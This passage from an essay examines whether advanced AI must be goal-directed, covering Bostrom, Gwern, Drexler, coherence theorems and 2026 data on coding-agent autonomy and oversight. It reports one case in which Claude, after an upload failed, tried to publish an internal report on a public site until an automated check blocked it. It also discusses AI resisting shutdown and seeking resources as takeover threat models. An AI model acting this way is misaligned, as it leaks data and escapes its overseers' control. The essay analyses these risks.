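By 2014 Bostrom was addressing the proposal directly. Three chapters after asking what a superintelligence's goals will be, he asks whether there could be "a general intelligence that is not an agent". He grants that Excel has no secret ambition to take over the world, and that this is part of what makes ordinary software safe. But he points out that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended. Those failures are survivable because the software is weak, which a superintelligent tool would not be.

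Bostrom thinks it is infeasible to avoid general intelligence by writing a separate program for every task, because there are too many tasks and they would change before the programmers finished. People would want software that could learn new tasks by itself, which takes general intelligence. He then argues that the powerful search such software relies on could produce dangerous plans and agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. These claims about usefulness and design are the argument for agency that is missing from his earlier chapters.

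Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build an agent on purpose. If engineers kept its values separate from its beliefs, they would know where to look to find out what it would pursue. This advice depends on their being able to build a system that way. It also treats agency as a design choice, which would make no sense if a superintelligence were an agent by definition.

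## The reply that competition will produce agents, 2016 to 2026

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that competition will push developers toward building agents, even if agency is a design choice. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that people let trading programs place their own orders because human approval takes too long, and Gwern generalized the point. The argument requires companies, armies and customers to want results, but despite the title, it doesn't require tools to want anything.

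Gwern gives two separate reasons for expecting agents to outcompete tools. An agent acts without waiting for a person, which makes it faster and cheaper than a tool. It also chooses its own data, calculations and experiments, which he thinks will make it more intelligent. If agents were only faster and cheaper, a tool could be as intelligent as any agent and still lose customers to it. The claim about learning is stronger, because it would mean that a system needs agency to become highly intelligent.

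### Speed and cost

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes one minute to approve the result. Dropping the clerk would save a tenth of the time. If the system becomes ten times faster, its step takes 54 seconds, and dropping the clerk would save more than half. The company now gives up much more speed by keeping the clerk, even though she works as quickly as before.

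In Gwern's example, human oversight causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading firm's decisions. However good its algorithm becomes, the firm can trade at most twice as fast as it does now, while a rival without human oversight can trade faster. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect that cognitive tasks still requiring humans would become bottlenecks across the economy, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

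People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and helped by choosing among its suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the human on the other team had made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

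He adds that customers rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver would rather be taken to her destination than be given an excellent route to follow. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post with a similar title, makes the same point by considering what a tool would recommend. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, but would then have to accept a worse plan.

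A later addition to Gwern's essay gives a commercial example. YouTube had a system that predicted which video a user would watch next. It replaced this with a system trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards for its actions. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations, and in 2019 the lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This change goes further than removing a clerk, because the system now selects videos partly for what they will lead people to do.

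Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The argument is convincing but limited. When speed matters, competition favors systems that act without waiting for permission, and a trading program or a car's fuel controller can do that without having any reason to resist being switched off.

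### Choosing what to learn from

On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns better if it can make choices, and he finds useful choices at every level of machine learning.

| What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to concentrate on | Attention mechanisms, which improved machine translation |
| Which examples to learn from | An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat, and asks for more cats |
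| How to design a neural network | Programs that search for better network designs |
| Which actions to try | The Go program AlphaGo, playing against itself |

A program that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees at which a glue fails. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests, while a program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed by a learner that picks its own grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

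For some tasks, a fixed dataset may contain almost nothing to learn from. A million random movements of a robot arm might not include one successful grip. A system can make progress by trying its best guess, observing the result and adjusting. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that appeared in none of the human games.

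Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents can at least match tools. An agent can always choose to just communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does, and more when actions help. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless and look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. He accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still think that agents and tools are equally intelligent. He also concedes that the extra choices make systems harder to build and can make them much more expensive to train.

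The main weakness is that very simple systems count as agents here. The glue-testing program chooses its own experiments, but it is a few lines of code that stop after ten tests. An attention mechanism makes choices in an even weaker sense. Neither is goal-directed in the sense the catastrophe argument depends on, so neither shows that intelligence requires that kind of agency.

The timing of the choices also matters. A laboratory could use a reinforcement learner to pick the training data for a translation system and then sell a translator that only translates. Agency during development would have improved the product without making the product an agent.

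Gwern's best answer is that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. A system that gains by choosing its training examples would gain more by searching the internet for them, and still more by running experiments. Learning then involves acquiring data and computing power, the kinds of resources that instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek. He even counts Karnofsky's map service as a "secret agent", because drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and their phones send back data on the results. He also assumes that Google constantly tests changes on users to increase use of the service. If he is right, the service does select for an outcome, but Google's staff chose that outcome and can change it.

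Language models are a harder case for Gwern's argument. They acquired much of their ability by predicting a largely fixed body of text, and developers trained them with rewards afterwards. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early model trained only on prediction, could already imitate agents well, which made him take more seriously the idea that a tool might produce agent-like planning. That is a reason to worry about tools, but it also suggests that a system can become quite capable before anyone lets it choose experiments.

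### Drexler's case that agents add little

Drexler answered the competition argument in 2019, as part of a wider account of AI as a collection of services. He argued that there is surprisingly little commercial or military incentive to build an "AGI agent", a single system that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. His objection was to this kind of agent, and he didn't deny that AI would act.

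Customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every skill AI could have. When customers want a new service, developers can use AI to build it, so they don't need an agent that teaches itself everything. Keeping the parts separate also lets developers test each one, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check one another's work.

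This is a good reply to the claim about learning. Systems can choose data and design networks inside a laboratory, while the products it releases have limited tasks. Drexler's services can include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded and their abilities stable. Gwern can therefore count a self-driving car as a success for agents while Drexler counts it as an ordinary service, so sales of such cars can't settle which of them is right.

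Drexler's position is a weaker forecast than it first appears. He concedes that people will probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many want to realize that dream. He also sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. But he denies that anyone has to build AGI agents to compete.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to control. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a delay of seconds can mean losing, so he expects competition to transfer control to AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious standards of success. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Even in an emergency, a leader could quickly scan the list and pick one. Slow planning can also allow fast action. US officials revised their nuclear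 strategy over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

The obvious objection to Drexler's argument is Gwern's chess example, in which a person also chose from a list of excellent options, and eventually the person's choices did more harm than good. But everyone in chess agrees on what counts as winning. A government deciding whether to risk a war for an ally has to decide what it values, and better calculation doesn't remove the need for that decision. So Drexler's argument is strongest where the aim is in dispute. It is weaker for a company whose only aim is profit, because that case is closer to chess.

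Another difficulty is that leaders can keep formal authority while giving up much of their actual control. Drexler suggests that strategies approved by humans could allow "great flexibility" in extraordinary circumstances. A general who approves a flexible plan but can't follow the reasoning behind it has left many important decisions to the system that carries it out.

### What users have handed over

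The prediction that people would build and buy agents has come true, most clearly in programming. According to a 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes how the company's staff have shifted from short chats to delegating long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

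Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides more detailed evidence. The study counts any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, as an agent, so it measures how closely people supervise these systems, not whether the systems have goals. Its data come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from 998,481 actions by systems that customers built on Claude.

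In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns changed most. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and it then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed as well as the models' ability.

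New users let Claude work without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving every step, they seem to have watched Claude work and stepped in when something went wrong.

In the customers' systems, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), as we would expect if approval is less practical when there are more steps. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see everything that happened in those systems.

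By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced that, on its individual and team plans, an automated check would by default replace a person's approval of each action. Programmers clicking "approve" had been in much the same position as the clerk in the insurance office. Users had been approving 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the permission checks turned off. Business customers' staff who used the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although keen users may have been more productive anyway.

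The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. This gives some support to Drexler, since programmers had almost stopped judging individual commands but still judged the overall approach. A plan to change software is much less important than a national strategy, though, and easier to check. The evidence shows that people can keep judging plans when they rarely judge individual commands, but not that they will continue to do so when the plans become too complicated to follow.

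### How much agents do unaided

Agents have also become much better at finishing work alone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how much of its own researchers' work agents could do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The improvement since March strengthens the argument from cost, but it is an improvement at work that people assigned to the agents.

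Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, while OpenAI maintained that "humans are still central to AI development". In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Gwern thought such rules, among other things, might hold agents back.

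In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. An agent that could write a whole program might still need someone to tell it what the program is for.

A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, regarded recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in AI's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, though AI could improve a model considerably without speeding up the whole process of making it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents control part of the computing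 power used to develop new versions of Gemini. If so, AI is now making some of the choices about computation that Gwern described. But those choices serve a project that people set up, and a model doesn't acquire goals just because an agent helped to build it.

### Long tasks and lasting goals

Most of this evidence shows long tasks done on request. One of Anthropic's customers, the self-driving company Nuro, leaves research agents running overnight to improve its test scores, and engineers review the results in the morning. The agents work for hours without supervision, but people chose the test and decide whether to use the code.

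During a task, such systems can still be agents in the behavioural sense. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automated check blocked it. Like the driver and unlike the route planner, Claude looked for another way round an obstacle, and it nearly leaked a document by doing so. The case doesn't show that Claude cared about the report once the task was over, or that it would have resisted an instruction to stop.

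The catastrophe argument depends on agents having goals that make survival and resources worth pursuing. An agent given a 45-minute programming job has little reason to seek either, but one assigned to run a business for ten years would have plenty. Competition could therefore gradually produce the dangerous kind of agent if customers keep assigning longer and less specific tasks. A separate dispute is whether market forces would also discourage customers from giving up control.

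Drexler recognized this danger. He thought people might build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and that these would present "particularly difficult problems". In its February study, Anthropic found a group of actions in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. These actions had an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, although some or all of the trades may have been simulated. An instruction to make a profit has no natural end, and more money nearly always helps to carry it out. If owners find that such agents earn more than agents with limited tasks, competition will favour them, however anyone defines intelligence.

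## The defence from coherence theorems, 2017 to 2026

Competition gives companies a reason to build agents, but that doesn't mean a highly capable system has to be one. Some defenders of the catastrophe argument claim that a capable system won't waste resources on inconsistent choices, and that a system with consistent choices behaves as if it is pursuing a goal. If they are right, agency follows from competence and doesn't have to be part of the definition of intelligence.

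The defence has three steps:

1. A highly capable system will not needlessly give up things it values.
2. A system that avoids such losses behaves as if it is maximizing expected utility.
3. A system that behaves in that way is pursuing goals.

Step 2 relies on coherence theorems, which show that if choices meet certain consistency conditions, we can represent them as maximizing expected utility.

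### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | C and 99 units |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | B and 98 units |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | A and 97 units |

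The agent ends with the A it began with and is 3 units poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat the same trades. The agent has followed a "dominated" strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing to trade) would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He doesn't say which topping is best, because any consistent ranking avoids the loss. He then considers a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for one child's liver transplant but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, moving the money would save more lives. Once moving money can't save any more lives, an observer can find a price per life,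 perhaps $500,000, that roughly fits all the administrator's decisions, even if the administrator has no such number in mind.

The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is about choices between gambles. It has four conditions, which the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also explains informally:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
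- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, but not when C is likely enough.

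An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it is maximizing expected utility. The trader's victim fails transitivity.

Failures of independence are harder to spot. Most people in one famous experiment preferred a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But most also preferred a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, which is the first choice with each chance of winning halved by a coin flip. Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. Before the coin flip, a person with both preferences pays a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the flip, she faces the original choice, so she pays another penny to switch back and ends up with the option she started with, two pennies poorer.

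Yudkowsky calls his examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and says they aren't proofs. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much calculation. He therefore claims that a machine far more intelligent than we are would look to us like something close to a maximizer of expected utility, because it would have corrected any wasteful inconsistency that we could notice.

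### Any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to step 3. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argued that every behaviour maximizes some utility function, including behaviour that is not goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system has a goal just because some utility function fits what it does.

Some function always fits, even for a robot that only twitches. The function can give 1 point at each moment if the robot does what its program makes it do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points otherwise. The robot always scores 1, so it perfectly maximizes this function. But the function only restates the program, and it gives us no reason to expect the robot to resist being switched off.

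The same trick works for the trader's victim, whose history was A, then C, then B, then A again with 97 units left. If the victim preferred that history to any other, it lost nothing it valued. The three swaps are a mistake only if ending up with A again is no better than having had A all along. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise points out that an agent's utility function could rank whatever happened above every alternative.

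Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed AI, but he argued that the reasons for expecting this come from facts about people and machines, not from the theorems.

Drexler made a related objection in 2019 by showing that a system can do very little and still meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A system that does nothing never makes inconsistent choices, and neither does one that acts only once. A translation program turns one text into another and stops. More knowledge makes it a better translator, but none of its translations could violate the conditions. A system can therefore be arbitrarily capable and meet the conditions trivially, without pursuing anything beyond its task.

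The argument for catastrophe also needs an agent that acquires more resources, but money pumps show only that an agent that would rather keep its money shouldn't throw it away. An agent that refuses every offer keeps its 100 units and is just as safe from the trader as one that spends all its time acquiring more.

### Preferences about outcomes

Defenders can reply by assuming that an agent cares only about what it has at the end, which rules out the odd utility functions. Ending with A and 97 units is then worse than ending with A and 100, so the three swaps are a mistake again. The twitching robot's function is also excluded, because it rewards actions rather than results. And if an agent cares about results in the distant future, instrumental convergence applies to it.

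This is a much better argument, but it adds a premise about what the system prefers, which is close to the premise in dispute. Consistency doesn't support that premise, because preferences about actions can be as consistent as preferences about results. For example, one trading program might rank its options only by final profit, while another also refuses to trade on inside information, even when nobody would find out. The second program may earn less, but a trader can't money-pump it if it ranks its options consistently and counts how it makes money as part of each option.

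There may be other grounds for the premise. Customers usually want results, and training that grades a system by its results would tend to remove loops that waste resources. But these arguments are about markets and training, and would give us a reason to expect goals even if nobody had proved a coherence theorem.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but proposes a connection he missed, roughly that a system is goal-directed if the best way to model it is as an optimizer. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because "it twitches" is a better model. Shah answered that many people's best model of a laptop is that it has goals, but that they needn't worry about laptops taking over the world. His critic could respond that the danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the model describes. That seems right, but the case for agency then depends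 on what we observe a system doing, as it did with Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power.

Katja Grace, who later used coherence as one of three reasons to expect agency, defends a weaker claim than the one Shah attacked. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence arguments describe a pressure toward such behavior. This is plausible for a system that already has goals to some extent. Its inconsistencies get in the way of those goals, so it has a reason to remove them and may become more goal-directed as a result.

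The pressure may be weak, however. The trader's victim got something it preferred at every swap, so no swap would obviously look like a mistake to it. Bales imagines an AI with the same circular preferences designing its successor. It could break the circle by making the successor prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to have A instead of C, and the original AI, which prefers C, would regard this as paying to make things worse. The original AI therefore has reasons both to fix the circle and to leave it alone, and which is stronger probably depends on how often it meets traders.

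### Agents that can't rank everything

Step 2 has a separate problem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley checked what the theorems cited in this debate prove. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four conditions to expected utility, but losses and exploitation play no part in it. "Dutch book" arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only the probabilities an agent can assign, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument behind his examples, does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

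Thornley doubts completeness in particular. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A trader can try to exploit the gap in her preferences. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. Then she swaps the album for the egg without the dollar, for the same reason, and is a dollar poorer. But her preferences didn't require her to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley argues that if she knows in advance what the trader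 will offer, and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against her preferences. The trader can't exploit her through the gap, even though she isn't maximizing expected utility.

The result also affects the other conditions. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most careful attempt to defend them, but Thornley points out that its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

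Part of this dispute is about the word "theorem". Yudkowsky used it loosely, for a family of results that each link one kind of self-defeating behaviour ("shooting yourself in the foot") to one kind of inconsistency. On that reading, Thornley is wrong to demand a single theorem that covers everything. But this doesn't help with the case of the album's owner, because she has done nothing self-defeating.

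Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if "preference" means only a disposition to choose, which is all we need to predict behaviour. In his favour, a single complete ranking, with the album at the top, fits everything the owner did. But on another day she might keep the egg, and an observer would need a different ranking.

The gap could matter for safety. An AI with no preference between staying on and being switched off, even when one of them comes with a small bonus, would have little reason to give anything up to stay on. If Thornley is right, the AI could have this gap without being easy to exploit.

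### Whether consistency is worth the cost

Even if the theorem were perfect, the argument would still depend on step 1, the claim that capable systems avoid needless losses. Bales points to company boards, which face ruthless competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. In theory, a trader could money-pump the board like the agent in the table. Companies still let their boards vote, presumably because this vulnerability rarely causes trouble or because voting has other advantages.

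Immunity to money pumps may not help an AI much either. To exploit inconsistent preferences, a trader has to know what they are, own the things the AI wants and bother to offer the right trades. A trader can also use fraud, threats or better information to exploit an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Consistency takes a great deal of calculation, and developers could spend the same effort teaching the system about financial markets, which might save it more money.

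Bales also finds that nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and just as much to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This seems strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales concludes that work to make AI more competent will probably push it toward consistency, mostly in situations it often meets and where people really would exploit it. This is sensible, though the pressure may be stronger for software than for company boards. He notes that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code, and nobody can read a board's preferences that way. Even so, he thinks the formal model sometimes matters less than "what sort of goals, if any, an AGI is likely to develop".

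### Tests of stated preferences

Researchers can now check whether more capable models are more consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether a single utility function fits a language model's choices across many scenarios.

A test like this can avoid Shah's objection by fixing the list of outcomes in advance, so that a model's answers can be inconsistent. There are eight ways to answer the three pairwise questions about A, B and C, and two of them are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, so random answers would produce about 30 circles. If a model produces almost none, a utility function fitted to its answers describes a real pattern in them.

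The study found that models' stated preferences fit together better as the models became more capable. It describes this as the emergence of value systems and warns that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer the model.

The finding supports the idea that consistency increases with capability. It is weaker evidence of agency, because choosing between described outcomes is different from acting to bring one about. The authors ask whether models are parroting opinions, and consistency alone can't answer that, since a model perfectly imitating one consistent person would also be consistent. Better evidence would be what a model gives up for a preferred outcome while doing real work.

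### Tests of how models fail

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in a different sense. They asked whether models that fail are steadily pursuing the wrong goal or are a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into bias, which is the error in its average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter around that average. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital scores 0, while one that names a different wrong city each time scores much higher.

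They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in the attempts with longer reasoning, although those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

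Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

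The researchers conclude that future AI failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellowship programme, describes failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". If this is right, it counts against the coherence defence, because greater capability would not reliably make AI systems more consistent.

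RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the paper equivocates between its technical measure and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, while a large model has a total error of 20, with 5 from bias and 15 from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 40% to 75%, but the large model's answers vary much less, so most people would call it more coherent.

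Another critic argues, in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, that the experiments don't settle why long reasoning is linked to error-incoherence. One of the hot mess paper's own results suggests that long reasoning isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models reason for longer because they have already gone wrong.

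Developers can also reduce variance by averaging repeated answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, so averaging 32 answers removed about 97% of it, but the bias did not change. Averaging works for questions that a model can answer repeatedly, but they recognize that it is much less useful when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

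The more serious limitation for the dispute about agency is that the tasks gave little opportunity for a wrong goal to appear. Nearly all of them had a correct answer or a clear target, and the researchers believe training had aimed the models at the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Consistent error isn't necessarily a sign of a goal either, since the model that always says "Sydney" may have the wrong information.

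The study doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because a model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still get a hard physics question wrong in a different way each time. Neither property is the same as pursuing a goal across changing circumstances.

Testing for that directly may be difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a measure that rates a mouse in a maze by how well we can predict its moves if we assume it is trying to reach some cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, random wandering fits the assumption as well as any other behaviour. If the mouse does reach the cheese, we still don't know whether it wanted that piece, any cheese or just a meal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the model the observer chose.

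That conclusion seems too strong, since an observer can replace the cheese with bread and see what the mouse does. But their examples, like the route planner's hundred journeys, show that we can't infer from a system's success at a task whether it would resist being switched off.

We can't tell from coherence either, because a system that resists and a system that doesn't can both be perfectly consistent. The two machines that made 32 paperclips can also both be perfectly consistent, though only one had a use for more resources. The defence gives some reason to think that a system that already cares about distant outcomes will waste less effort pursuing them as it becomes more capable, but no reason to think that a capable system will care about them in the first place. Greater consistency might only make the paperclip machine that switches itself off do so more reliably.

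## Drexler's case for intelligence without agents, 2019 to 2026

If capability doesn't bring a concern for distant outcomes with it, people might be able to build AI that outperforms humans at every task but pursues no goals of its own. Eric Drexler's 2019 report describes how. Drexler, who then worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, develops at length the complaint that arguments for AI catastrophe overlook whole kinds of AI system. He also explains how general capability could come from many parts that each do a limited job, an explanation missing from Karnofsky's map service example.

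### Learning and doing

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is similar. Drexler objects that both definitions describe only competence, while people also use "intelligent" for the ability to learn. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he could still solve hard problems, and we would still call him intelligent.

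Learning and competence nearly always go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. They train a system, then release a fixed version that does the work without learning from it. Even in reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards only during training. Drexler thinks people who forget this imagine a superintelligence as a single being that keeps changing as it acts, so nobody can be sure what it will do next. Developers can test a fixed version before they release it, and it will not change afterwards.

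The criticism is a little unfair to the two definitions, since neither mentions learning. Readers assume it from their experience of people. The distinction also offers less safety than it seems to. Rohin Shah, who had objected to the coherence argument the year before, pointed out that a fixed system can still learn on the job if it has an external memory. He later added that such a system could learn the genetics a dangerous plan required by reading a textbook, so it wouldn't have to practise the plan and fail where its developers could see.

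### The mind-shaped slot

Bostrom warns against assuming that AI will resemble us. He asks readers to imagine the space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a tiny cluster. Drexler replies that minds of every kind form a tiny cluster in the larger space of possible intelligent systems. An analyst who models AI as a rational agent removes human emotions and values but keeps the role that a mind plays in guiding an individual through life, which Drexler calls the "mind-shaped slot". He argues that people expect whatever fills this slot to have many features that organisms need but machines don't.

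| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Evolution in small steps | Research and development |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| Spread of knowledge | Teaching and imitation | Copying files |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Existing continuously | Necessary | Optional |
| Acting on the world | Necessary | Optional |

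An animal has to keep itself alive, but a translation program can run for half a second whenever someone needs it. This difference weakens any inference from human minds to machines. It doesn't show that agents will be rare, because nobody will build most of the systems in Drexler's larger space of possible systems. He accepts that mind-like systems may be an "attractor", meaning that AI development could end up at them from many starting points. He calls it a crucial question how many starting points lead there.

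Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, suspects that many arguments for AI catastrophe do assume agency by defining intelligence as goal achievement. Humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and evolution made us individuals with open-ended goals. If progress in AI comes mainly from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, Ngo expects it to produce similar agents. He adds that many researchers hope to reach superhuman AI by training agents in simulated worlds, where they could interact fairly freely with their surroundings, as our ancestors did.

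Drexler anticipates this in his report. He expects researchers to keep training curious, exploratory agents, and thinks this may even be necessary for general intelligence. But he argues that human-like skills don't require human-like goals, and that developers could transfer the skills to a more compact system with a limited job. This seems possible, though developers would have to build the worrying kind of agent first. Drexler agrees that such training brings special risks.

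### Bounded tasks

People worried about AI have usually treated optimization power as a source of danger since Yudkowsky introduced the term. Drexler argues that more optimization can make a system safer when its task is bounded, meaning limited in scope and duration. Engineers design race cars for speed and buses for carrying passengers, so neither can do the other's job. Similarly, developers who optimize a translation system for quality and low running costs will get one that can't plan a car's route, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translations. He expects that well-optimized parts will also have no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

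This works only if the measure of success includes a penalty for resources used and side effects. Bostrom's example of an agent that makes 32 paperclips shows why. Suppose success is worth 1, there is a 1% chance that the agent has miscounted, and each recheck halves that chance. The first recheck is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. With no penalty for rechecking, the agent always gains by doing it again. With a penalty of 0.001 per recheck, it stops after three, because a fourth would be worth only about 0.0006. Even a small penalty is enough, but it has to cover everything the agent might use or damage, and the developers have to remember to include it.

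Drexler then uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit the instrumental convergence thesis:

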